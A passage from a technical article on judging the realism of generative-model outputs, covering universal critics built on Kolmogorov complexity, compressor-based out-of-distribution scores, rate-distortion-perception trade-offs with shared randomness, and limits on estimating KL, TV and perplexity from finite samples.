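$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \frac{L(Q)}{B} \;\le\; \frac1B\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^B\big] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The gap between the bounds shrinks as $1/B$. If describing the birdless model takes 100 bits, the gap is 100 bits for a single picture, 1 bit per picture for a batch of 100 and 0.01 bits per picture for a batch of 10,000. The average score of the batch is at least $0.5B - 100$, which is positive once the batch has more than 200 pictures. An observer who knows P and Q exactly needs far fewer pictures, but the universal critic has to work when Q is unspecified.

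The universal critic needs no training, whereas the discriminator in a GAN depends on Q and must be retrained as the generator changes, which Theis blames for the instability of adversarial training. For any batch and any computable Q, the universal critic's score is at least $\log_2(Q/P)$ minus $L(Q)$. A test designed for a particular alternative Q can therefore outscore it by at most $L(Q)$, a constant that matters less as the batch grows.

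### Memory

Theis interprets the difference between these scores as a difference in memory. Many existing scores rate one picture at a time, without an original to compare it with. They correspond to an observer with no memory, so if a generator produces the same good portrait a thousand times, the last copy scores as well as the first. A divergence corresponds to an observer with unlimited memory. People in rating experiments are in between, because they see a series of pictures and can learn to recognise patterns that a generator repeats.

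Batched critics also lie in between. Theis proves that a batch's score is the sum of the scores an ideal observer would give its items one by one. This observer knows P, starts with the weights $\pi_n$ as its beliefs about which distribution is producing the items, and updates those beliefs after each item.

Suppose a generator produces the same photograph every time. A typical CIFAR10 photograph takes about 6,800 bits in the PixelCNN++ code. If the photograph's shortest description is about as long, the first copy scores around zero. The second copy adds another 6,800 bits in that code but only a few bits to the shortest description, which can specify a repeat of the first copy, so the score rises by nearly 6,800.

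In another respect, the universal critic is far more powerful than any person. If a secure pseudorandom generator stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits, its outputs score about 128 minus a constant, even though they pass every feasible test of randomness. Theis concludes that a low score is sufficient for high perceptual quality but not necessary. Restricting the mixture $S$ to fewer distributions could model human limits, but Theis does not try to work out which ones.

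### Objections to the universal critic

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. Theis compares the universal critic to an exact Bayesian calculation, which is often impossible to carry out but still gives approximations a target. A lossless file compressor gives a partial approximation. The compressed file and the decompression program together form a program that prints $x$, so $K(x)$ is at most the compressed size plus a constant. Using the compressed size in place of $K(x)$ therefore overstates $U(x)$ by at most a constant. A very high score is still evidence against P, but a low score may only mean that the compressor missed a pattern.

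The value of $K(x)$ also depends on the programming language. A translator lets a program in one language run in another, so the two values differ by at most the translator's length. This difference hardly matters for a large file, but a translator of 1,000 bits could cancel the whole score of the 1,000 heads. Someone could also design a language with a very short command for one particular patternless sequence, and that sequence would score nearly 1,000. Theis replies that such constants become negligible in large batches, but acknowledges that prior assumptions matter more when there are few examples. The reply is therefore weakest for a single picture, the case that motivated the score.

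A memorised training image also passes. A model that only reproduces its training set has a very long description, because the description has to include every image, and this makes the lower bound on the model's average score useless. Theis accepts this result because nobody could tell a single training photograph from a new real one. Copying is a fault of the model rather than of the image, though a batch large enough to contain repeats would reveal it.

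Like KL(Q‖P), the formula also requires the value of $P(x)$, which researchers don't know for real photographs. Theis considers it reasonable to assume a good approximation of $P$, given how powerful generative models have become. An approximation may be enough when the score is used to guide another program, such as an image compressor. It is less useful for evaluating the best generator available, because any model that stands in for $P$ has faults, and those faults would be scored as realistic.

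### File compressors as a substitute

Serrà and colleagues had already tested a score of this kind for detecting foreign images. They subtracted the compressed size of each image from $-\log_2 P(x)$, computed by a model trained on CIFAR10. They did this because they had observed that these models' probabilities mostly reflect how simple an image is. For models trained on CIFAR10, the correlation between compressed size and log-probability was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor.

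They tested PixelCNN++ and another model, Glow, with a compressor called FLIF. The AUROC values were as follows:

| Foreign images | Glow, probability only | Glow, with compressor | PixelCNN++, probability only | PixelCNN++, with compressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 0.024 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
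| CIFAR100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |

Theis cites these results as support for the universal critic and writes that the problem "virtually disappears". That is true of the simple images, but PixelCNN++ remains close to chance on CIFAR100 and gets worse on TinyImageNet. These two datasets are harder because they share some kinds of objects with CIFAR10, so not all of their images are really foreign.

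The choice of compressor can matter as much as the choice of programming language does in theory. When Serrà and colleagues trained Glow on pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as the foreign images, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the method to diffusion models and reports results comparable to the best generative methods of the time.

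These experiments distinguish one collection of images from another, which is easier than finding subtle faults in generated images. They also don't show that the score would remain reliable if a program searched for images that minimise it. Such a search usually needs a score that changes smoothly with the image, and Theis leaves open what a smooth counterpart of a file compressor would look like.

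### Guidance in score distillation

Score distillation, a technique for making 3D models from a text prompt, may already use a second approximation. A program uses a diffusion model trained on ordinary pictures to adjust the 3D model so that its rendered views look right. The program adds noise to a view to give $z$, and the diffusion model estimates how to change $z$ to raise $\log p(z \mid y)$, where $y$ is the prompt.

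Following this signal alone amounts to looking for the most probable picture, which should fail in the same way as the run of heads. Theis notes that Poole and colleagues, who introduced the technique, did get blurry scenes this way. Their good results came with strong classifier-free guidance, which changes the quantity that the program raises to

$$(1+v)\log p(z \mid y) - v\log p(z),$$

where $v$ is the strength of the guidance. The term $p(z)$ ignores the prompt, so it is a mixture over all possible prompts. When $v$ is large, the program in effect raises the ratio $p(z \mid y)/p(z)$, which compares the target distribution with a broad mixture of alternatives. Theis argues that score distillation works because this ratio approximates a universal critic.

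*Text-to-3D with Classifier Score Distillation* (Yu, Guo et al., 2023) found that the guidance term alone can produce good 3D models. This fits Theis's account, but the paper interprets the term as an implicit classifier, which may be the simpler explanation. By Bayes' rule, $p(z \mid y)/p(z)$ equals $p(y \mid z)/p(y)$, so raising this ratio makes the prompt easier to guess from the picture, but a picture can unmistakably show a dog without being a realistic photograph of one. The mixture also contains only the kinds of picture that the diffusion model produces for some prompt, whereas $S$ contains every computable source of faults. Theis mentions that score distillation tends to produce oversaturated colours, and suggests choosing the mixture of alternatives more deliberately.

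*Decoupled DMD* (2025) studies a related task, training image generators to work in only a few steps. It concludes that the improvement comes from guidance, while a separate term that matches distributions keeps the training stable. A simple constraint on means and variances could also prevent collapse, though distribution matching corrected errors better. At least in this setting, the guidance ratio alone does not seem to be enough to measure realism.

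### Compression under a universal critic

The universal critic also helps explain a puzzle in data compression. When a program compresses an image to fewer bits than an exact copy needs, the designer may want the reconstruction to be close to the original and realistic. If realism means that reconstructions have exactly the distribution P, theory predicts that the best schemes need common randomness, which means random bits shared by the encoder and the decoder.

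A decoder without random bits can produce only one output for each message. If $R$ is less than $H$, messages of $R$ bits per symbol allow too few outputs to match a source with an entropy of $H$ bits per symbol. The decoder must use random bits to add the missing variety, and its output can stay closer to the original if the encoder knows those bits too. According to Hamdi and Gündüz, the best schemes need $H - R$ shared random bits per symbol for many distributions. For fair coin tosses compressed to a tenth of a bit each, the shared randomness is nine times as long as the message. Yet Hamdi and Gündüz know of no neural compression program whose developers have reported needing large amounts of shared randomness.

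In *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz explain the discrepancy by replacing the requirement on distributions with one on critics. They define a critic as any function $\delta$ for which the average of $2^{\delta(x)}$ under P is at most 1, so high scores are rare for real data. For coin tosses, one critic measures how far the share of heads is from its expected value, and another measures the longest run of heads, which is usually about ten in 1,000 fair tosses. People who make up sequences tend to keep their runs too short. A compression scheme must keep the average score bounded as the sequences get longer, for every critic that a program can approximate from below. Bounding the average score of a universal critic is enough, because no other critic in this class exceeds it by more than a constant.

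They prove that common randomness is unnecessary if the number of reconstructions in a batch grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of each one. Deterministic schemes then achieve the same trade-off between message length and closeness to the original as the best schemes that must match the data distribution exactly.

The proof uses a codebook, a fixed list of possible reconstructions, and each message gives the number of one entry. The designer draws every entry from P in advance, so a single reconstruction looks realistic. A batch can reveal the codebook if two reconstructions use the same entry, but for $B$ reconstructions and $R$-bit messages, the probability of this is at most about $B^2/2^R$. With 1,000-bit messages and a million reconstructions, it is below $10^{-289}$.

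The result changes if the number of reconstructions in a batch grows faster than the number of possible sequences. The requirement then becomes equivalent to matching the distributions, and common randomness is useful again. For sequences of 1,000 coin tosses, such a batch would contain more than $2^{1000}$ reconstructions. The exact amount of randomness needed for batch sizes between these extremes is an open question.

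The compression program never has to compute $K$, so it does not matter here that $K$ is uncomputable. A scheme that satisfies the most powerful critic also satisfies weaker ones, including human observers to the extent that their judgements are computable. The authors compare this to security proofs that assume an attacker with unlimited computing power.

The main theorem assumes that the symbols are independent, which pixels are not, although a companion result for single items drops this assumption. The theorem also requires only that each critic's score stay bounded, and the bound can differ between critics. It therefore does not guarantee a low score for an image of any particular size.

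In their 2026 survey, Hamdi and Gündüz call the result a compelling explanation of why developers have not needed common randomness. They contrast it with weaker requirements that check only the distribution of each symbol. A scheme that produced only 0101… and 1010…, equally often, would meet such a requirement for fair coin tosses, but a universal critic would give both sequences high scores.

The survey also proposes using batched critics for coordination problems, in which separate agents must act together despite limited communication. For example, two search drones might need to choose flight paths whose joint distribution matches the designer's target. Hamdi and Gündüz expect that fixed schemes will be enough when a critic examines one pair of paths at a time, and that large batches will require common randomness, but nobody has proved this.

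## Realism compared with faithfulness to an original or a prompt

A program for sharpening blurred photographs could ignore its input and return a random real photograph. Its outputs would have exactly the distribution P, so their divergence from real photographs would be zero. Blau and Michaeli use this case to show that perfect realism is always attainable, and that it does not guarantee that an output resembles its original.

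*An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (Yang, Mandt and Theis, 2023) distinguishes full-reference measures, which compare an output with its original, from no-reference measures, which score the output alone. A full-reference measure would penalise a program that returns random photographs, but a divergence or a no-reference measure would not.

### Matching the outputs alone or for each input

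A marginal comparison pools all the outputs and compares their distribution with P. A conditional comparison takes each input $y$ separately and compares the outputs for $y$ with the distribution of real items that correspond to $y$, such as the sharp photographs that could have produced a given blurred one.

The same distinction applies to models that follow prompts. Suppose that half of all prompts ask for a cat and half for a dog, and that a model answers each with a flawless picture of the other animal. Half of its pictures still show cats and half show dogs, so the marginal divergence is zero, but TV for each prompt is 1 because every picture shows the wrong animal.

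A conditional match always implies a marginal one, because the overall distribution is an average of the distributions for the separate inputs. With the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,Q(x)\big) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_y\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x\mid y)\,\|\,Q(x\mid y)\big).$$

If real and generated items come with the same mix of inputs, the right-hand side is the divergence between the real and generated distributions of input-item pairs. It therefore limits how well an observer who sees both the prompt and the picture can tell real from generated. A low score computed from the pooled pictures alone limits only an observer who never sees the prompts, so it is no evidence that the model follows them.

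Even a perfect conditional match doesn't make every output correct. Suppose a blurred photo of a number plate is equally likely to show any of ten plates. A restorer with zero conditional divergence returns each plate a tenth of the time, so its output is sharp and realistic but wrong nine times out of ten. Yang and colleagues warn that heavily compressed images can look highly realistic but misrepresent the original, and that two users may receive different versions. They say this could have severe consequences with security camera footage, for example.

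### The perception-distortion trade-off

Blau and Michaeli asked how realistic restored images can be if their average error must stay below a limit $\delta$. They defined the perception-distortion function, written here as $T$:

$$T(\delta) = \min_{Q(\hat x\mid y)} D(P,Q) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(x,\hat x)] \le \delta.$$

The distortion $\Delta$ measures the error between an original $x$ and its restored version $\hat x$, and $Q$ is the marginal distribution of the restored images. The minimum is over all rules for turning a degraded input $y$ into an output, including random ones.

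$T$ never rises as $\delta$ grows, because a looser limit only adds permitted rules. If the divergence is convex in its second argument, as every f-divergence is, $T$ is also convex. It then falls fastest where the error is lowest, so allowing slightly more error there improves realism the most. Both properties hold for any choice of $\Delta$.

A curve that never rises could be flat, which would mean there is no trade-off. Blau and Michaeli therefore proved two further results. The first assumes that the input does not determine the original. If only one rule minimises the average error, its outputs may have distribution P, but an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of originals and inputs can break the match. If several rules tie for the lowest error, at least one fails to match P. No distortion measure can therefore guarantee realism across tasks, although a particular task may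 have no conflict between low distortion and realism.

For example, suppose the original is −1 or 1 with probability 0.4 each and 0 with probability 0.2, and Gaussian noise with variance 1 is added. The estimate with the lowest squared error is a weighted average of the three values, so it can fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Guessing the most probable value minimises the chance of being wrong, but this rule never guesses 0, like the model that never draws a bird. If 0 never occurred among the originals, the same rule would output −1 and 1 equally often, so its outputs would match P exactly.

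Blau and Michaeli saw both faults when they removed noise from their mixture of handwritten digits and blank images. Minimising squared error gave blurry digits. Choosing the most probable image gave more and more blanks as the noise increased, because the blank image was 5,400 times as probable as any one digit image.

"The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" also compares 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold. None combined very low error with a very good realism score on any of the six distortion measures used. The realism score was NIQE, which compares statistics of a single image with those of natural images, so it is only a stand-in for the divergence in the paper's theory.

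### A Gaussian example

Suppose the original $x$ is a single number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the input is $y = x + \text{noise}$, where the noise is independent and also has variance 1. An estimate of the form $ay$ has a mean squared error of $1 - 2a + 2a^2$ and a variance of $2a^2$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12\left[\frac{1}{2a^2} - 1 + \ln(2a^2)\right].$$

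| Output | Mean squared error | KL(P‖Q) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| $y/2$, the most accurate estimate | 0.5 | 0.153 |
| $0.6\,y$ | 0.52 | 0.030 |
| $y/\sqrt2$, rescaled to match P | 0.586 | 0 |
| Random draw from the distribution of $x$ given $y$ | 1.0 | 0 |
| Random draw from P, ignoring $y$ | 2.0 | 0 |

The most accurate estimate has a variance of only 0.5, so extreme values are too rare. The best possible observer could tell a single estimate from a real value 58% of the time. Multiplying $y$ by 0.6 instead of 0.5 raises the error by 4% but removes four-fifths of the divergence.

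No perfectly realistic rule has an error below 0.586. For any output $\hat x$ computed from $y$, with or without extra randomness, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}(x-\hat x)^2 = 0.5 + \mathbb{E}(\hat x - y/2)^2,$$

because the error of the best estimate is uncorrelated with anything computed from $y$. A realistic output has a standard deviation of 1 and $y/2$ has one of $\sqrt{0.5}$, so the last term is at least $(1-\sqrt{0.5})^2$, or 0.086.

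Posterior sampling, a random draw from the distribution of $x$ given $y$, doubles the minimum error. The draw varies around $y/2$ exactly as the original does, so the last term is also 0.5. The same argument applies to any distribution with finite variance, which gives Blau and Michaeli's theorem that perfect marginal realism never requires more than twice the minimum squared error.

Posterior sampling also achieves conditional realism, but rescaling does not. An observer who sees $y$ can always identify the rescaled output, because it equals $y/\sqrt2$ exactly and a real original almost never does. The same observer can distinguish a posterior sample from a real original no better than chance.

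### The price of realism in compression

In restoration, the blur or noise decides what information survives, whereas a compression program can choose what to keep. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, extended the trade-off to include the rate, the number of bits spent on each item:

$$R(\delta,\tau) = \min_{Q(\hat x\mid x)} I(x;\hat x) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(x,\hat x)]\le\delta,\;\; D(P,Q)\le\tau.$$

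The rate-distortion-perception function is the minimum mutual information $I(x;\hat x)$ between an original $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat x$, given limits on the distortion and on the divergence between their distributions. Mutual information is the average number of bits that the reconstruction gives about the original. With no limit on the divergence, the function reduces to Claude Shannon's classical rate-distortion function.

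Requiring perfect realism, $\tau = 0$, generally raises the curve. Suppose the source produces a 1 with probability 0.1 and a 0 otherwise, and the decoder receives no message. If the decoder always outputs 0, it is wrong 10% of the time. A realistic decoder has to output 1 at random 10% of the time, so it is wrong 18% of the time. The curves with and without the realism requirement meet at zero error, where every reconstruction equals its original. For squared error, Blau and Michaeli proved that perfect realism needs no extra bits if the error is allowed to double.

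Realism also changes how a compressor should allocate bits. In classical compression of a Gaussian signal with several components, those with variance below a threshold get no bits. Chen and Khisti (2026), in *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory*, report that when a realism constraint is active, every component gets some bits, including the low-variance ones that often carry an image's fine detail.

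### Matching each symbol or the whole sequence

Compression theory usually deals with long sequences of independent symbols, for which perfect realism can mean two things. In *On the Rate-Distortion-Perception Function*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022) call perfect realism weak if each output symbol has distribution P, and strong if the whole output sequence has the same joint distribution as a real one. The earlier coin-toss scheme that produced only 0101… and 1010… is perfectly realistic only in the weak sense.

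The choice determines whether the encoder and decoder benefit from sharing random bits. Chen and colleagues illustrate what shared bits can do with a random point on a circle of radius 1, which the encoder must describe with a single bit:

| Scheme | Mean squared error | Outputs uniform on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| The bit selects one of two fixed points inside the circle | 0.595 | no |
| The bit names a half of the circle, and the decoder picks a random point on it | 1.189 | yes |
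| Shared random bits choose how to halve the circle, and the decoder outputs the midpoint of the correct half | 0.727 | yes |
| The bit selects one of two fixed opposite points on the circle | 0.727 | no |

In the second scheme, the decoder's random choice adds error that the encoder can't anticipate. Sharing the random bits avoids much of this error. But the last scheme does equally well without randomness, and its outputs all lie on the circle, as real points do. Only an observer who saw several outputs would notice that they always fall on the same two points. Chen and colleagues therefore question whether a requirement on distributions is the right way to describe the quality of a single item.

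For long sequences, weak perfect realism provably needs no shared randomness. If each symbol's distribution may deviate slightly from P, the decoder needs no random bits, because a long message contains enough variety to spread over all the symbols. According to Chen and Khisti, strong realism without shared randomness raises the squared error to exactly twice the lowest possible at the same rate. An ordinary encoder is enough to achieve this if the decoder uses posterior sampling.

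Hamdi and colleagues worked out the intermediate cases for a Gaussian source with variance 1. If the message has $R$ bits per symbol and the two sides share $R_c$ random bits per symbol, their formula for the lowest error under strong realism simplifies to

$$2 - 2\sqrt{\big(1-2^{-2R}\big)\big(1-2^{-2(R+R_c)}\big)}.$$

At half a bit per symbol, the lowest error with no realism requirement is 0.5, and the results include the values from the restoration example:

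| Shared random bits per symbol | Lowest error under strong realism |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.61 |
| unlimited | 0.586 |

Weak realism reaches 0.586 without shared bits. Chen and Khisti also cite a result that the Gaussian is the worst case, so any other source with variance 1 can do at least as well at this rate.

In video, a previous frame that the encoder and decoder both have can supply shared randomness. Hamdi and colleagues show that this works if only the new frame has to look real, but fails if the new frame must also match the joint distribution with the previous one, because an observer who sees both frames could detect that the decoder had used the old frame as a source of random bits. According to Chen and Khisti, matching frames jointly makes motion more consistent, but an early error tends to persist in later frames, whereas matching each frame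 separately leaves more freedom to correct it.

### Shared randomness in practice

Engineers usually share randomness through a seed. *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes* (Flamich and Gündüz, 2026) describes schemes in which the encoder and decoder use the same seed to generate the same pseudorandom list of candidate outputs. The encoder picks a candidate at random, using a rule that depends on the original, and sends its position in the list so the decoder can look it up. With a suitable rule, the output can follow any conditional distribution the designer chooses, including one that makes it perfectly realistic. The seed adds only a small, fixed number of bits.

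The main drawback is computing time. For general-purpose schemes of this kind, the average number of candidates grows at least exponentially with the information sent, so sending 30 bits would take about a billion candidates. One method avoids a single huge search by sending a noisy version of the image in many small steps. A diffusion model then removes the remaining noise and, if the model is good enough, the result is almost perfectly realistic. Flamich and Gündüz report that an implementation on graphics processors cut the encoding time for medium-sized images from hours to a few seconds.

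Strong realism requires a long supply of truly random bits, which a short seed doesn't provide. This may not matter in practice, because if the generator is secure and the compression scheme is efficient, no efficient observer without the seed can detect that pseudorandom bits replaced the truly random ones. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* also proves that shared randomness isn't needed when the critics are universal and inspect single items or moderate batches.

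### Whether nearly perfect realism is cheaper

Few applications need perfect realism. Allowing a tiny deviation from it may avoid most of the loss in faithfulness, depending on how the deviation is measured.

Hamdi and colleagues prove that if the TV between whole output sequences and real ones approaches zero as the sequences get longer, the decoder can match the real distribution exactly with the same message rate, shared randomness and error in the limit. A coupling argument makes this plausible. If the TV is 0.001, the decoder can correct the distribution by changing its output in only one case in a thousand. The average error barely changes as long as rare cases can't contribute much to it, which is true for finite alphabets and for Gaussian sources with squared error.

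A fixed tolerance in Wasserstein distance does save something. Chen and Khisti present a 2025 theorem by Qu and colleagues for strong realism without shared randomness. If $E$ is the lowest squared error at a given rate and $\tau \le E$ is the permitted squared Wasserstein distance per symbol, the error becomes

$$E + \big(\sqrt{E}-\sqrt{\tau}\big)^2.$$

With $E = 0.5$, a tolerance of 0.01 lowers the error from 1.0 to 0.87, and a tolerance of 0.05 lowers it to 0.73. The decoder does this by taking a weighted average of the posterior sample and the most accurate reconstruction, with weights that depend on $\tau$.

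These outputs are close to real ones but fairly easy to detect. For the Gaussian source and a tolerance of 0.01, their variance is about 0.87 instead of 1, and an observer who measured it over a few thousand symbols would almost certainly notice. The saving therefore comes from giving up indistinguishability over long sequences, which may be acceptable for people who can't perceive such small differences.

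The remaining case is a fixed tolerance in TV, such as 0.1 for the whole sequence. Hamdi and Gündüz report a conjecture that the best schemes would still need large amounts of shared randomness. Researchers have proved this only for outputs whose symbols are independent and identically distributed.

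## Estimating a divergence from a finite sample

The theory of compression assumes that the designer knows P. For real photographs or texts, researchers have only a sample from P, so they have to estimate the divergence. A sample can often show that P and Q differ, but without strong assumptions it can't show that they are equal.

### Log loss on held-out data

Language models and some image models can compute $Q(x)$ for any item. Developers of such models set aside some real items during training and later average $-\log Q(x)$ over them. With enough items, this average, the held-out log loss, approaches

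$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log Q(x)] = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where the entropy of P, $H(P)$, is the same for every model. The difference in loss between two models therefore equals the difference in their KL divergences. If one model's loss is 20 bits higher than another's, its divergence is at least 20 bits, because the other's can't be below zero. Log loss can therefore rank models and show that a model is imperfect.

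The loss can't show that the divergence is zero, because nobody knows $H(P)$. A loss of 6,800 bits per photograph is perfect if the entropy is 6,800 bits, but 1,800 bits too high if the entropy is 5,000. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a sample helps very little here. Suppose a million photographs contain no repeats. P could still be uniform over a set of only 200 trillion pictures, since a million draws from such a set contain no repeat 99.75% of the time. The entropy would be 47.5 bits. A method that relies on how often items repeat, and assumes nothing about P, can't reliably guarantee that the entropy is higher than roughly this. With a loss of 6,800 bits, the best guarantee would be that the KL divergence is below about 6,750 bits. Doubling the sample would lower that bound by only 2 bits.

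The loss can also be misleading when a model computes densities rather than probabilities. Computers store colour intensities as whole numbers, so a model can make its loss arbitrarily low by putting ever narrower spikes of density on those numbers. Theis and colleagues describe the usual remedy of adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each intensity. The loss on the noisy data is then never lower than the loss of a corresponding model of the original whole numbers.

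For models that can't compute $Q(x)$, researchers used to draw samples, place a small Gaussian on each one and compute the log-probability of real data under the resulting mixture, with higher values being better. Theis and colleagues show that this can fail badly. On handwritten digits, a simple clustering-based model scored 313 nats, while samples from the true distribution scored 243.

Even an exact log loss reveals little about how the samples look. Theis and colleagues describe a model that draws 99% of its samples from white noise and 1% from a good model. Its log loss is at most 4.61 nats higher than the good model's. For a small photograph with 3,072 colour values, this is about 0.002 bits per value, which would usually disappear in rounding. Even if the good model were perfect, the TV between the mixture and the real data would be about 0.99, and an observer could tell whether a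 single item was real or generated more than 99% of the time.

Conversely, if 1% of outputs come from a model with poor samples and 99% come from a lookup table of training images, nearly every output looks real, and the loss is again at most 4.61 nats higher than the model's own. The lookup table alone would have a very poor loss, because it gives almost no probability to new photographs.

### Events too rare to appear in the sample

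Suppose that Q gives zero probability to an event that occurs once in a million draws from P. KL(P‖Q) is then infinite, but the probability that a test set of 100,000 items doesn't contain the event is $(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000}$, or about 90%. The held-out loss would then be finite and might look very good. Even with a million items, there is a 37% chance that the event doesn't appear, and a researcher needs about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it.

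TV is much less sensitive to such an event. An omission of this size can change TV, or the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, by at most one millionth. Averages of unbounded quantities have the same problem as KL. If one text in a million is a billion words long, these texts add 1,000 words to the average length, but most samples of 100,000 texts contain none of them.

### Choosing between two models

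Often the developer only wants to know which of two models is better. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, ask when a sample from P can settle this. They assume that the evaluator knows both models exactly. A divergence is $c$-weakly evaluable if some procedure, given enough test items, picks a model $Q_1$ over $Q_2$ only when

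$$D(P,Q_1) \le c\,D(P,Q_2) + \varepsilon,$$

except with a small probability $\delta$. The number of items may depend on $c$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, but not on P or the models. If this works with $c = 1$, the divergence is strongly evaluable. A divergence that researchers can estimate to any accuracy is always strongly evaluable, and whether the converse holds is an open question.

How well a finite sample estimates the largest gap over a class of yes-or-no tests depends on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of items that the tests can split into flagged and unflagged in every possible way. For example, tests that flag a picture if its brightness exceeds some threshold have VC dimension 1. Any single picture can be flagged or not, depending on the threshold, but no threshold flags only the darker of two pictures. Tests that flag pictures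 whose brightness falls within some range have VC dimension 2. If the class contains every possible test, the largest gap is TV, and the VC dimension is infinite when there are infinitely many possible items.

Aiyer and colleagues prove a sharp division:

- If the VC dimension is a finite number $v$, a sample can estimate the gap to any accuracy. The number of items needed is at most on the order of $(v\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.
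- If the VC dimension is infinite, the gap is weakly evaluable with $c = 3$ and with no smaller factor.

A simple rule achieves the factor 3 for TV. Let $A$ be the set of items to which $Q_1$ gives more probability than $Q_2$, and let $\hat p$ be the share of test items that fall in $A$. The rule picks the model whose own probability for $A$ is closer to $\hat p$. If it picks $Q_1$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(Q_1,Q_2) = |Q_1(A)-Q_2(A)| \le |Q_1(A)-\hat p| + |Q_2(A)-\hat p| \le 2\,|Q_2(A)-\hat p|.$$

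With enough items, $\hat p$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $P(A)$, so the right-hand side is at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q_2)+\varepsilon$. Going from P to $Q_1$ by way of $Q_2$ adds one more $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q_2)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q_1) \le 3\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q_2)+\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.05$, about 18,500 test items are enough, however complex the items are. If the two models' TV distances from P are 0.1 and 0.4, the rule will almost certainly pick the better model, but if the distances are 0.1 and 0.25, it may pick the worse one.

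You can't tell from the rule how large either TV is. Suppose a model draws uniformly from $10^{18}$ possible pictures. P might be the same distribution, making TV zero, or it might be uniform over some unknown half of the pictures, making TV 0.5. A million real pictures look the same either way, because the only clue is how often a picture repeats, and the chance of any repeat is about one in a million or less. Aiyer and colleagues use a hidden half like this in one of their proofs. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help the observer, because the only obstacle is the sample size.

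KL divergence is not even weakly evaluable. Aiyer and colleagues construct two models that are identical except that they swap the probabilities of two rare items. The first model gives one item a probability of one in a million and the other a probability smaller by a factor of $e^M$, and the second model does the reverse. Suppose P is equally likely to be either model. If $M$ is two million, the correct model has a divergence of zero and the other has a divergence of 2 nats. A test set of 100,000 items contains neither rare item about 90% of the time, and in those cases no procedure can do better than chance, so any procedure picks the wrong model at least 45% of the time overall. A larger factor $c$ doesn't help, because the correct model's divergence is zero. The same argument works for a larger test set if the two items are made rarer and $M$ larger.

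The same construction works for the Rényi divergences with $\alpha > 1$,

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_x P(x)^\alpha\, Q(x)^{1-\alpha},$$

which approach KL(P‖Q) as $\alpha$ approaches 1. These are worst-case results and need extreme ratios between the models' probabilities. An evaluator who knows that the ratios stay within narrow limits could do better, but the sample alone can't establish such limits.

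Capping the effect of each rare item doesn't always make a divergence weakly evaluable. The coverage profile is the probability, under P, of items for which $P(x)/Q(x)$ is at least some number $N$. It can't exceed 1, but it still isn't weakly evaluable, because a tiny change in P can move the ratio for a common item across $N$. It becomes strongly evaluable if every item that P can produce has at least some fixed probability and no ratio is too close to $N$.

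### What perplexity can do

Developers of language models usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the average loss equals that of a uniform choice among 20 tokens. Perplexity ranks models in the same order as log loss when the models use the same tokens and test data.

This order can be very different from the order by TV. Suppose that 99% of real pictures are of a common kind and 1% are of a rare kind. Model A produces the rare kind with the correct probability of 1%, but 50% of its pictures are smudges that never occur in reality. Model B produces the rare kind with probability $0.01\,e^{-100}$ and the common kind otherwise.

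| | TV from P | KL(P‖Q) in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, half smudges | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Model B, almost no rare pictures | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With enough test pictures, model A will have the lower log loss. Aiyer and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that log loss can't weakly evaluate TV. It also can't weakly evaluate a version of KL that ignores a small share of P, chosen to make the divergence as low as possible. No method can strongly evaluate that version, and it isn't known whether any can weakly evaluate it.

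They do find a condition under which perplexity works. If at least one model's probability for every item is within a factor of $1\pm\Delta$ of the true one, and $\Delta$ is at most on the order of $\varepsilon^2$, the model with the lower loss has a TV of at most $\varepsilon$ from P with probability at least $1-\delta$. This takes on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ items. But a model that meets the condition already has a TV of at most $\Delta/2$, so the result helps only when one of the candidates is almost perfect, which a test set can't confirm.

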